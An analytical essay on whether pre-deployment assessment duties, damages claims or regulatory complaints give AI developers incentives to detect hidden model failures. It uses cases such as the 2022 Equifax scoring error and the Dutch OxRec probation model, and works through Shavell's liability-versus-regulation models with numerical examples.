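# Pre-deployment assessment and damages claims as incentives against hidden AI model failures

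## What hidden model failures are and who can act on them

A hidden failure is a fault in an AI model that harms people who either do not notice the harm or cannot trace it to the model. Banks, employers, police forces and advertising platforms use models to score, rank or match millions of people, so one fault can affect many of them before anyone checks for it. The harm is often also diffuse, meaning that it is spread across many people who each lose too little to sue alone. Lawmakers can respond by requiring developers to assess a model before release, or by letting injured people claim damages afterwards or complain to a regulator. These tools differ mainly in who has to discover the fault.

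One of the best-documented cases is a scoring error at Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, which sells lenders scores that summarise how people have repaid their debts. According to a consent order (a settlement with the regulator) from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), Equifax changed the code on a server that prepares inputs for its scoring models on 17 March 2022. Until 8 April, the server worked out some date-dependent inputs as if the date never changed. One of these inputs was whether a customer had ever fallen 60 days behind on a credit card. By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received a score at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB concluded that thousands of them "may have been offered" worse credit, but nobody seems to have counted how many actually were.

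Credit scoring is old technology by the standards of AI, and here the scoring formulas had not changed but had received bad data. This makes no difference to a borrower, who sees an interest rate or a refusal but not the score she would have had if the server had held the right date.

Equifax told lenders about the three weeks of errors only in May, according to bank executives cited by The Washington Times (2022). One bank learned that 18% of its applicants in that period had wrong scores. A mortgage trade publication broke the story in August and Equifax confirmed it, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. By then the error had been over for four months, and many of the loans had long since closed.

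### Why a failure stays hidden

Some victims of a model failure cannot tell that they were harmed. Global Witness, an international non-profit, ran test job advertisements on Facebook in six countries to see who would be shown them. Advertisements for mechanics went mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. A woman who would have applied for the mechanic's job but was never shown the advertisement would not know she had missed it. The pattern showed only in a comparison between groups, which no single user could make. Campaigners had to take the matter to the French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, as NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* recounts. In October 2025 the watchdog ruled that the system discriminated indirectly by sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, disagrees.

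Other people see the harm but not its cause. A rejected job applicant knows she was rejected, but among the possible reasons is a model's score she may never hear of. In January 2026 job seekers sued Eightfold, alleging that its software gives applicants scores from zero to five that employers use to decide whom to look at. Their complaint, described in HCAMag's *Lawsuit claims AI recruiter compiled covert files on job candidates*, says applicants "may not even know Eightfold exists". The plaintiffs want the law to treat such scores like credit reports, which come with a right to an explanation. Eightfold disputes the claims (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*). The suit is about secrecy and does not establish that any score was wrong, but an applicant who doesn't know she was scored can't tell whether her score was wrong.

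Other people know the cause but lose too little to do anything about it. After August 2022, anyone who read the news could suspect Equifax. The class action that followed covers about 4 million people. If that count and Equifax's own are both right, more than 3 million of them had scores off by fewer than 10 points, and many of those will have lost nothing. The lead plaintiff's loss was unusual. She says the error pushed her into a car loan that costs about $150 a month extra, according to Insurance Journal's *Equifax May Face Class-Action Suit After Credit-Score Glitch* (2022). That is $1,800 a year, a real loss but still small compared with the cost of a federal lawsuit.

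A remedy for one of these obstacles does little for the others. Telling applicants that a model scored them helps people who feel a harm but cannot find its cause. Pooling claims helps people with small losses. Neither helps the woman who never saw the advertisement. To find harms like hers, somebody has to test the model on many people at once, and the developer is usually best placed to do it.

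### Who answers for a model, and how

The developer is whoever builds the model or system, and the deployer is whoever uses it on people. For a hypothetical tool that ranks job applicants, the developer is the software company that trains and sells the tool, and a deployer might be a supermarket chain that uses it to rank its applicants. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, calls the developer a provider.

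A pre-deployment assessment is testing and documented risk analysis done before anyone uses the model. The software company might, for example, check before the first sale whether its tool ranks equally qualified men and women alike. Britain's Home Office had independent scientists at the National Physical Laboratory test a face-matching algorithm that it intends to use in a new national service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Every British police force already uses another algorithm to search its database of custody photographs, which the same laboratory tested only after it was in service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* of that test.

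Damages are money that a court orders the responsible party to pay to the people it harmed. If the ranking tool wrongly ranked a qualified applicant too low, a court might order the software company to pay her the wages she lost. In a regulator complaint, a person asks a public authority to investigate. The same applicant could complain to her national data protection authority, which might order the company to fix the tool, but she would receive no money.

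Whether a court awards damages depends on the liability rule. *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by the economist Steven Shavell (2005), sets out the two basic rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, so the software company owes the applicant her wages however carefully it tested. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than what courts call due care, so a company that had run every test a court could reasonably expect would owe her nothing. In a negligence case, the court also has to determine how much care was right and how much the injurer took, as well as how much harm it did. For a model, this means finding out what tests the developer ran, and the developer has the records.

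### From the fault to the sanction

A fault leads to payment only after a series of events, and the Equifax case is useful because almost all of them occurred.

1. The fault exists. The bad code ran for three weeks in March and April 2022.
2. Someone notices. Lenders and the public learned of the error from Equifax or through the trade press.
3. Someone traces the harm to the fault. Equifax did this itself, in an analysis of how far each score had shifted. A borrower with a poor rate and no access to that analysis could only guess.
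4. Someone acts. The Florida car buyer sued in August 2022, on behalf of everyone affected.
5. The claimant wins, or the other side settles. After four years of litigation Equifax agreed to pay $100 million while denying any wrongdoing, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The final hearing is due on 22 January 2027, as class counsel announced in DiCello Levitt's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached*.
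6. The claimant collects. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2026), class members have to send in a claim form within 90 days of the notice date to be eligible for payment. If all 4 million did so, the fund would come to $25 each at most.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation, including the chance that injurers will never be sued.

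Someone who complains to a regulator does not have to prove a loss in court, and an authority with powers to investigate can do much of the tracing. Groups can sometimes complain on behalf of people who do not know they have been affected, as in the Facebook case. But somebody still has to notice a problem and tell the authority. When a search should have found nobody, the British face-matching algorithm wrongly returned a candidate 5.5% of the time for Black subjects and 4.0% for Asian subjects, against 0.04% for white subjects, according to Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Liberty Investigates, cites documents indicating that people inside government and the police had known of a bias for more than a year. But the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator,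 said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Tracing can fail even after the authorities fully understand the fault. In 2018 the Dutch probation service adopted OxRec, a model that estimates the chance that a suspect or convict will reoffend. Its staff weigh the estimate when they advise prosecutors and judges, and they use the model about 44,000 times a year, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). In 2025 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security investigated algorithms for the first time. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, concluded that OxRec had not made correct predictions at any time since its introduction.

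The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) explains that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison, and gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published model's 0.571. The Inspectorate estimated from computer simulations that about 21% of people would have landed in a different risk category for general reoffending, and about 6% for violent reoffending. Seena Fazel, one of the model's original developers, told NL Times that the errors arose in the local software, in which the original developers had no part. He also thinks the Inspectorate overstated the effect, because predicted risk shifted by about 1 percent on average in his own simulation of 100,000 people. Both estimates could be right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out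 in an average, and a small shift can move someone near the boundary between two categories.

The fault is known precisely, but nobody can say whom it harmed. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the responsible minister, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that it is impossible to establish afterwards whether probation officers would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently. The advice always rested on a human judgement, and nobody can rerun that judgement with the correct score. A defendant who wanted damages would have to show that the outcome would have been different. Most people with a wrong score also had no reason to complain, because the correct score would usually have been higher. If the errors harmed anyone, it was the public, through crimes that closer supervision might have prevented,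 and no victim of such a crime would think of suing over a formula.

Unlike a damages claim, a duty to assess applies before there is a victim, and an inspector can enforce it by asking for the documents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before risky processing of personal data. The Inspectorate found that the probation service had no DPIA for OxRec or its three other risk tools. It could establish that breach without identifying anyone OxRec had scored wrongly.

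That is a real advantage, but OxRec does not support it well. The law already required a DPIA, and the service ignored that duty for years until an inspector asked. It is also unclear whether a DPIA would have caught two swapped formulas, since it is a risk analysis and not a check of the code. The Inspectorate made a separate recommendation to verify the software. A duty to assess does not rely on victims noticing the fault, but it does rely on someone checking that the assessment took place, and on the assessment being able to find the fault.

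At Equifax, at least, the right test is easy to identify. The company eventually worked out how far the faulty code had shifted people's scores, and it could presumably have made much the same comparison before 17 March 2022 by running the old and new code on the same files. Would a duty to assess, the prospect of paying damages, or the prospect of complaints to a regulator have made it do so?

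## Estimating what a developer expects to pay for a hidden failure

Nobody outside Equifax knows what the company expected to lose by skipping the comparison, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a software company sells employers a model that scores 1,000,000 job applicants a year and has a 25% chance of containing a hidden fault. A faulty model will wrongly reject 20,000 people that year, who lose EUR 300 each, or EUR 6 million in total. (Each might lose, for example, a one-in-twenty chance of a job worth EUR 6,000 more than their alternative.) Before release, the company can run a test for EUR 400,000. If the model is faulty, the test has an 80% chance of finding the fault, which then costs EUR 200,000 to repair.

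In this screening example, society gains from the test. The test finds a fault in one release out of five (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2), and each time the company spends EUR 200,000 on a repair and prevents EUR 6 million of harm, a gain of EUR 5.8 million. The average gain per release is 0.2 × EUR 5.8 million = EUR 1.16 million, or EUR 760,000 after subtracting EUR 400,000 for the test.

The company does a different sum. It pays for the whole test and the whole repair, but it bears only some of the harm, and only if the harm comes back to it as damages or in some other form. Call the part it expects to pay in the end the share of harm paid. Testing makes sense for the company if

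0.2 × (share × 6 million − 0.2 million) > 0.4 million,

which works out to a share above about 37%. Put differently, the company has to expect a fault that slips through to cost it more than EUR 2.2 million. For any other model, the share at which testing starts to pay is

(cost of the test ÷ chance that it finds a fault + cost of the repair) ÷ total harm.

### Why individual suits cost so little

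If all 20,000 victims sued and won, the company would pay for 100% of the harm, and it would test. Now suppose that 5% of the victims (1,000 people) find out what happened to them, and that one in ten of those sues and wins. The company then pays 100 people EUR 300 each, a total of EUR 30,000, or 0.5% of the harm. Only one release in four has a fault, so the average bill per release is EUR 7,500. A test that would avoid most of that bill costs EUR 400,000.

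At a share of 0.5%, the company has no financial reason to repair even a fault it already knows about, because a EUR 200,000 repair saves it only EUR 30,000. The repair saves more than it costs only when the share exceeds 3.3%. So even if a regulator gave the company the test result for free, the company might well leave the fault unrepaired, unless courts are much harsher on companies that knew about a fault.

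In this example, lack of detection is the main reason so few victims sue and win, but fixing it alone isn't enough. If somebody wrote to all 20,000 victims and still only one in ten sued and won, the share who win would rise to 10%. If instead everyone who found out unaided sued and won, it would be 5%, and both figures are far below 37%.

Some people find out and still lose in court because they cannot prove the cause. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) attributes this to the complexity of rules that models learn from data, combined with secrecy about them. Claimants in the screening example would face a further difficulty even if they had the model's full records. If each victim lost a one-in-twenty chance of a job, 19 out of 20 would not have been hired anyway, so a court that asks whether a claimant would more likely than not have been hired has to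 answer no for nearly all of them.

In his 2005 survey, Shavell describes a theoretical remedy for uncertainty about who caused a harm. Under proportional liability, a court awards the victim's loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. The defendant's expected payment then equals the harm it causes, which gives it the right incentive to take care. But the court has to know that probability, and for an AI model, the developer is usually the one who could calculate it.

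The size of the claim also matters, because a victim with EUR 300 at stake will not spend EUR 500 on a suit. This can leave society worse off. Shavell gives an example in which an accident is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the risk to 1%. The victim would lose $100 and a suit would cost $200, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no care and society loses $100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take care, and the total expected cost of care, accidents and lawsuits would be $4. It is reasonable for an individual victim to ignore this saving, because the benefit of her suing goes to people who never get hurt.

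The EUR 30,000 excludes the company's own legal bills, which also give it a reason to avoid being sued. Those bills would have to reach EUR 21,700 per suit before the total for 100 suits, including the EUR 30,000, came to EUR 2.2 million. A company might spend that much on the first case to avoid a precedent, but probably not on all 100.

Delay further reduces what a developer expects to pay. The Equifax settlement, for example, will have taken nearly five years. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money, EUR 100 payable in five years costs it only EUR 68 today. Unless the court adds interest, damages that arrive this late have to cover 54% of the harm, rather than 37%, to make testing worthwhile.

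A court could in principle make up for the missing claims by applying a damages multiplier to its awards, but in the screening example the multiplier would have to be 200 to bring the share back to 100%.

### Developers that cannot pay

Even a company that is sure to lose in court may be unable to pay the full damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It therefore takes too little care. It may also take up an activity that it should have avoided. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a firm also has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear.

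The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, as the screening example shows. Suppose the software company has assets of EUR 2 million and every victim would sue. Under strict liability, skipping the test costs it EUR 500,000 on average, a quarter of its assets. Running the test costs EUR 440,000, including the occasional repair, and leaves a 5% chance of a missed fault that would ruin the company, which adds another EUR 100,000 on average. The total is EUR 540,000, so the company skips the test. Under negligence, a company that has done what the court expects owes nothing for the missed fault. Testing then costs EUR 440,000 and skipping the test still costs EUR 500,000, so the company runs the test. This assumes that the court would regard the test as due care and could find out whether the company ran it. Neither assumption is safe when most judges have never seen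 this kind of software tested.

The obvious concern is start-ups, which may be unable to pay damages. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), AI tools that give legal services are a classic judgment-proof case because the providers are often young companies with little money. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt any developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Most hidden failures with diffuse harm would lead to much smaller damages. EUR 6 million would bankrupt a start-up but not a large software company.

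A lack of claims can easily be mistaken for a lack of assets. The literature long used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof injurer" as synonyms. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating injurers who escape being caught from those who are caught but can't pay. The distinction matters in the screening example. Almost any company can afford EUR 30,000, so its assets are irrelevant as long as victims sue one by one. They start to matter once somebody pools the claims and the bill approaches EUR 6 million. Forcing every developer to hold more capital or insurance would do nothing about the 19,000 victims who never find out.

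### Reputation and customers' contracts

Companies also test because they fear losing business, and the calculation can include those losses. Losing EUR 2.2 million in cancelled contracts is as bad for the software company as losing it in court. If exposure would cost it EUR 10 million in sales, it will test once it thinks the chance of exposure is above 22%.

As an incentive, reputation has one advantage over damages. One discovery can be enough to harm a developer's reputation if it reaches the press, whereas damages add up only as each victim finds out and sues. A single trade publication made the Equifax error public. Equifax may not have lost much business as a result, though, because lenders have only two other big bureaus to turn to.

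The best case for leaving safety to the market comes from formal models of competition. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Accidents damage the agencies' reputations or lead to fines, and both the agencies and the provider can spend money to make accidents rarer. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider has no reputation at stake in the model, but it also gains from safety because it can bargain for a higher fee. It captures only part of the value it creates, however, and so may spend too little. If the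 law makes the provider liable for accidents, the outcome is similar, because the fees adjust.

Two of the model's assumptions do not hold for hidden failures. One is that an accident costs the firm something, but a hidden failure costs it nothing until somebody notices. The other is that harm counts only when it shows up in a firm's costs. A rejected applicant is not a customer of the software company or, in most cases, of the employer. So "more than the industry would like" could still be far too little for the applicant.

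The employer has some interest in a good model, since it wants the best applicants, but it notices some errors more than others. If the model lets through a bad candidate, the employer finds out within months. If the model rejects a good one, the employer never sees how she would have done, and it loses little as long as the next candidate is nearly as good. Lenders are in the same position. They notice the borrowers who default, but not the ones who were scored too low to get a loan and would have repaid it. I expect customers to push hard against models that accept bad applicants and hardly at all against models that reject good ones.

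A careful employer could still refuse to buy without seeing test results, or insist that the developer pay for any claims. But developers often shift liability to their customers instead. According to Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI's terms of service in June 2023 disclaimed liability and required users to cover third-party claims against the company. A software company with such terms could pass even its EUR 30,000 on to the employers, who cannot see inside the model. The employers might then demand a lower price, which would return the cost to the developer, but only if they had some idea of how risky the model was. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that such contracts divide losses between developer and deployer and give nothing to the person harmed. It also warns that when several parties could each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of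 the loss will do too little to reduce it.

### Estimating the numbers for a real model

For a real model, someone has to estimate seven numbers: the chance of a fault, the number of people it would harm, the loss per person, the price of the test, how often the test finds the fault, the cost of repair, and the share of the harm the developer would pay for. The developer can get quotes for the test and the repair, but the other five are harder to estimate.

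A developer can estimate the chance of a fault from the share of its past releases that turned out to have one. This estimate will be too low because it leaves out faults nobody has found yet. To learn how often a test catches a fault, the developer can plant known faults in a copy of the model and count how many the test finds.

A developer can estimate the number of people harmed by running the faulty and correct versions on the same files and comparing the results, as Equifax and the Dutch Inspectorate did after the event. A changed score is not necessarily a harm. Over 600,000 people had an Equifax score at least 10 points too low, but the CFPB would say only that thousands of them may have been offered worse credit. The harm also depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. The screening example covers one year, but OxRec had been in use since 2018 when the Inspectorate reported in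 2025. If the hiring fault went unnoticed for three years, the harm would be EUR 18 million, and the company would test if it expected to pay 12% of that.

The loss per person is the least certain number in the estimate. For a loan, one can compare interest rates, but for a job one has to guess both the applicant's chances and what the job was worth to her. When a model wrongly rejects one applicant, someone else usually gets the job, so the loss to society is smaller than the loss to the victims. The screening example ignores this, so its figure of EUR 760,000 is on the high side.

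The share can be estimated as above, by multiplying the fraction of victims who find out by the fraction of those who then sue and win, and discounting for delay. Past settlements can show how many people submit a claim form when told they can. Expected losses of business are then added.

The table shows what happens if a single number in the screening example is wrong.

| Change to the example | Value of the test to society | Share at which testing pays the developer |
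|---|---|---|
| None | EUR 760,000 | 37% |
| Chance of a fault is 10%, not 25% | EUR 64,000 | 87% |
| Test finds the fault two times in five, not four | EUR 180,000 | 70% |
| Each victim loses EUR 100, not 300 | minus EUR 40,000 | 110% |
| Each victim loses EUR 1,000, not 300 | EUR 3,560,000 | 11% |
| Test costs EUR 100,000, not 400,000 | EUR 1,060,000 | 12% |

A required share above 100% means that the test costs more than the harm it prevents, so society should not want it either. The share exceeds 100% if victims lose EUR 100 each, and comes close if only one release in ten is faulty. Whether a test is worth requiring therefore depends heavily on the loss per victim and the proportion of faulty releases, neither of which is well known.

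The finding that victims suing alone will not make a developer look for hidden failures is much more robust. If both guesses behind the 0.5% are three times too low, 15% of victims find out and three in ten of those sue and win. The share is then 4.5%, still less than half of what the company needs in the most favourable row of the table.

### Four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation

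If damages give too little incentive, the obvious alternative is to order the company to test. In 1984, Shavell named four factors that should decide between liability and safety regulation: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, how likely they are to be sued, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law followed these factors fairly well, since it leaves ordinary accidents mostly to liability and sets direct rules for hazards to health and the environment.

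The low chance of a suit is the clearest reason to favour regulation. In his later survey, Shavell says that the state is often the better enforcer against harms such as invisible, odourless carcinogens, because the victims don't know that they are being harmed. An applicant rejected by a faulty model is much more like these victims than like someone whose car has been hit, because the applicant may not know that the model failed.

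Ability to pay is also a reason to prefer regulation, but only for small developers. A company with EUR 1 million can afford a EUR 400,000 test but could not pay EUR 6 million in damages, whereas a company as large as Equifax can afford both.

Liability normally makes better use of knowledge than regulation, because the developer knows its model and data and can judge better than an official which test is worth running. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that the regulator has to set one standard for everybody because it cannot see how much harm each firm might do. In the table, requiring the EUR 400,000 test for all hiring models gains EUR 3.56 million where victims lose EUR 1,000 but wastes EUR 40,000 where they lose EUR 100. With a hidden failure, however, the developer doesn't know about the fault either until it looks. It knows how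 to look, but liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge only if it expects to pay. A regulator needs to know much less to require a comparison of how a model ranks equally qualified men and women. The problem is harder where the knowledge is divided, as with OxRec, whose original developers had no part in the software that went wrong.

Writers at Lawfare who compared regulation with tort law, the law of damages for wrongs, for the most advanced AI models would choose regulation if they had to choose one, with tort law in an important but subsidiary role. They were considering much larger dangers than a bad score. I think the case for regulation is stronger for hidden failures in that they are less likely to lead to a lawsuit, but weaker in that they do less harm.

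Liability usually has lower running costs than regulation, because courts do nothing until there is harm, while a regulator has to deal with every model, including the three in four that have no fault. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* considers tort law cheaper for very unlikely events for the same reason. But courts are expensive when they do act. Shavell cites American estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that a victim receives, and the ratio must be worse for small claims. If each suit cost both sides and the court EUR 2,000 together, 20,000 suits would cost EUR 40 million and transfer EUR 6 million in damages. Regulation looks cheap by comparison, provided that faults are common enough. If only one release in ten has a fault, the required test gains society EUR 64,000 per model, and a regulator that spends more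 than that on checking each one uses up the whole gain.

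## Deciding whether to require assessment as well as liability

A legislature that orders developers to test still has to decide whether to keep liability as well and, if it does, how strict the order should be. Shavell answered both questions for the kind of firm described in his 1983 formal model, which is simple enough to apply to hidden failures.

### How the model works

A firm decides how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident would cause harm h. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across firms. Society wants each firm to choose the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

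x + p(x) h

The more harm a firm could do, the more care it should take.

Under liability, the firm pays only if someone sues. That happens with probability q, and the firm can never pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) q min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. This is the same problem with a smaller harm in it. A firm that could do $100,000 of harm, with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, takes the care that would be right for a firm that could do only $72,000 of harm. That is too little. Care still rises with the harm a firm could do, but only up to the level of its assets, so this firm takes no more care than one that could do $80,000 of harm.

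A regulator can order a level of care directly, so q and y no longer matter. Because it can't tell firms apart, though, it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would be right for a firm that could do an average amount of harm. Firms that could do less harm than that spend too much on care, and firms that could do more spend too little.

When the law uses both, each firm must meet the standard and also faces damages, so it takes the level of care the standard requires or the level liability would induce, whichever is higher. The standard then changes the behaviour only of the less dangerous firms, which would fall below it under liability alone. Shavell shows that the regulator should therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it anyway. If liability is too weak to make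 any firm exceed the standard, the regulator should set the same standard as it would without liability, and liability makes no difference.

The model assumes that every firm obeys the standard. According to a footnote, imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. That is reasonable if an inspector is much more likely to catch a missing test than a victim is to sue. That condition may not hold, since the Dutch probation service went years without the assessment that the law required for OxRec.

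### The numerical example

In Shavell's example, the probability of harm after spending x dollars on care is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each extra dollar removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. The harm, h, is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The right level of care is 10 ln(0.1h), or $69 for the least dangerous firm and $92 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so the best standard without liability is $86.12.

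Shavell then calculates the best standard to use alongside liability for three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The cost columns below, which follow from the same formulas, show the average firm's cost of care plus expected harm. This total would be $94.62 if every firm took exactly the right care.

| Assets | Chance of suit | Best standard alongside liability | Cost, liability alone | Cost, $86.12 standard alone | Cost, both |
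|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | $94.73 | $96.13 | $94.73 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | $96.17 | $96.13 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | $99.44 | $96.13 | $96.13 |

With strong liability, the $70 standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, and it saves a tenth of a cent per firm. With weak liability, even the most dangerous firm would spend only $80 of its own accord, so the full standard does all the work. Using both is clearly worthwhile only in the middle row, where it costs 8 cents less than the standard alone. (Shavell's text ranks liability alone above the standard alone in that row. The formulas put it about four or five cents behind, but using both is still best.)

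These savings are small, and the model leaves out the cost of running either system. Shavell suggests an accident risk of about 0.03% and a legal cost of $200 per accident, which comes to 6 cents per firm and would use up most of the 8-cent saving. In the top row, any inspection would cost more than it saved. The stakes are low because care is very effective in this example, so the gain could be larger elsewhere. The example therefore gives only weak support for using both tools in general.

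### What follows for hidden failures

Under the formula, liability leads a firm to go beyond the full standard only if the harm it could do and its assets, each multiplied by the chance of a suit, both exceed the average harm for which the regulator set the standard. In the example, the most dangerous firm could do $100,000 of harm and the average is $55,000. If all firms had ample assets, liability would therefore add nothing to the standard once the chance of a suit fell to 55%.

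The chance is far lower for hidden failures. The software company in the screening example expects to pay 0.5% of the harm when victims sue one by one. At that share, a developer would go beyond the standard only if its model could do more than 200 times the average harm. If the average were EUR 6 million, the model would have to be able to cause more than EUR 1.2 billion of harm, and the developer would need at least that much in assets. The bottom row of the table applies to all other developers. The regulator should set the assessment standard as if victims could not sue, because lawsuits will not make up for a standard that is too low.

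Liability could still matter for the few models that far more people use than the typical one, especially if the share of harm that leads to successful claims rises. At a share of 10%, a model has to be only ten times as harmful as the average for liability to push its developer past the standard, and the most widely used hiring or credit models might well be. Liability and assessment therefore complement each other when claims succeed often enough to push the developers of the most harmful models past the standard, but not often enough to make the standard unnecessary.

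The range disappears for a single developer deciding on a single test. The company in the screening example tests without an order if it expects to pay more than 37% of the harm. If it expects to pay less, it tests only when ordered to. Developers must differ for liability to lead some of them to test and the standard to make the rest do so.

In an extension of the model, part of the harm is the same for all firms and could be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, but only the regulator knows which. Firms expect the average, $10,000. If firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 when the true amount is $10,000 and $81 when it is $20,000. When the true amount is zero, the regulator should set no standard, since firms are already too careful.

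This could happen with AI models. A developer sees only its own releases, while an authority that has read hundreds of assessments might know that faults are more common than most developers think. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell firms what it knows, because the information is too technical. That seems doubtful for fault rates, and publishing them would be cheaper than a stricter standard. However, publishing them would have little effect on a developer that expects to pay 0.5% of the harm, since doubling its estimate of the risk would only double a very small expected payment.

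### Courts that developers cannot predict

Shavell's argument depends on some victims not suing and some firms being unable to pay. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue for using regulation and liability together even if every victim sues and every firm can pay. They reason that, under negligence law, a firm has to choose its level of care before it knows how much care a court will demand.

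This uncertainty has two opposite effects. A firm that spends a little less may escape liability if the court is lenient, while a firm that spends a little more reduces its chance of having to pay for the whole accident. If the firm is fairly sure what the court will demand, the second effect is stronger and it spends too much. If it has little idea, a few extra dollars hardly change its chances in court, and it spends too little.

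Shavell's numbers can illustrate how uncertainty about what courts will demand affects a firm's spending on care. Suppose a firm could do $55,000 of harm, which makes $86.12 the right amount to spend on care. The firm expects courts to demand that amount on average, with a bell-shaped spread around it. If the standard deviation is below about $8, the firm spends too much, and if it is above that, the firm spends too little. At a standard deviation of $16, it spends about $84.

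The regulator then adds a minimum standard. Kolstad and colleagues assume that no court will demand less care than the regulation does, so the firm can rule out the most lenient courts and expects a stricter one. In this illustration, a standard of about $75 is enough to raise the firm's spending from $84 to $86.12. The firm was already spending more than $75, so the standard affects its spending only by changing what it expects from a court. For this reason, the best standard is again lower than the right level of care. If the firm was already spending too much, any standard that changes its expectations pushes its spending further above the right level.

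The published version of the argument, from 1990, had a gap. In a short comment with the same title, *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out that it calculated the firm's expected damages from the average harm over all accidents. It should have used the average over the accidents for which a court makes the firm pay. These may be more harmful than average, because the same facts that make an accident more harmful can lead a court to demand more care. The argument holds if courts award damages for the harm expected beforehand instead of the actual harm, and if the probability of an accident does not depend on the facts that shape the court's view. Ewerhart and Schmitz consider these assumptions mild.

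Judges have so little experience with tests of AI models that developers can hardly know what a court would demand. Negligence liability produces too little care under that kind of uncertainty, and adding a regulatory standard helps. But this reasoning applies only to failures that reach court, and most hidden failures never do. Kolstad and colleagues suggest using regulation alone where each victim loses so little that she might not notice, even if there are many victims.

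### Rich firms, poor firms and partial awards

In Shavell's model, all firms have the same assets and face the same chance of a suit. AI developers range from start-ups to some of the largest companies in the world, which strengthens the case for using both assessment and liability.

Suppose that half the firms in the numerical example have ample assets and always face a suit, while the other half have no assets. Liability alone would work very badly, because the firms without assets would take no care. The $86.12 standard alone costs $96.13 per firm, as before. When liability is added, the best standard is about $84.60 and the cost falls to about $95.84. The poor firms meet the standard, and the more dangerous of the rich firms exceed it.

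On average, these firms expect to pay for half the harm they cause. Liability added nothing in the bottom row of the table, where every firm faced a 50% chance of a suit. The average share of harm paid can therefore mislead a legislature, which needs to know whether some developers expect to pay for most of the harm they cause, even if the typical developer expects to pay for very little.

If a court always holds a developer liable but awards only half the loss, the developer takes the same care as if it faced a 50% chance of paying full damages, because only its expected damages affect its decision. A law that doubles the number of successful claims but halves each award therefore does not change the developer's incentive.

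### Should passing an assessment protect a developer from suit?

Developers that have to pay for an assessment may ask for a safe harbour in return, meaning a rule that protects them from liability if they have met the requirement. US law has precedents for and against such protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court decided that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a medical device bars injury claims against its maker. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it decided that approval of a drug does not.

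A safe harbour, which would end liability for firms that meet the standard, conflicts with the advice to lower the standard. Shavell's $70 standard is good policy only because the threat of damages makes most firms spend more than $70. With a safe harbour, every firm would spend exactly $70, and the average cost would rise from $94.73 to about $120. With the full $86.12 standard, the average cost is $96.13 if firms are protected and about $95.79 if they are not, because liability then makes the more dangerous firms spend more than the standard requires. A legislature can therefore set a low standard and keep developers liable, or set the full standard and protect them, but protecting them under a low standard would be much worse than either.

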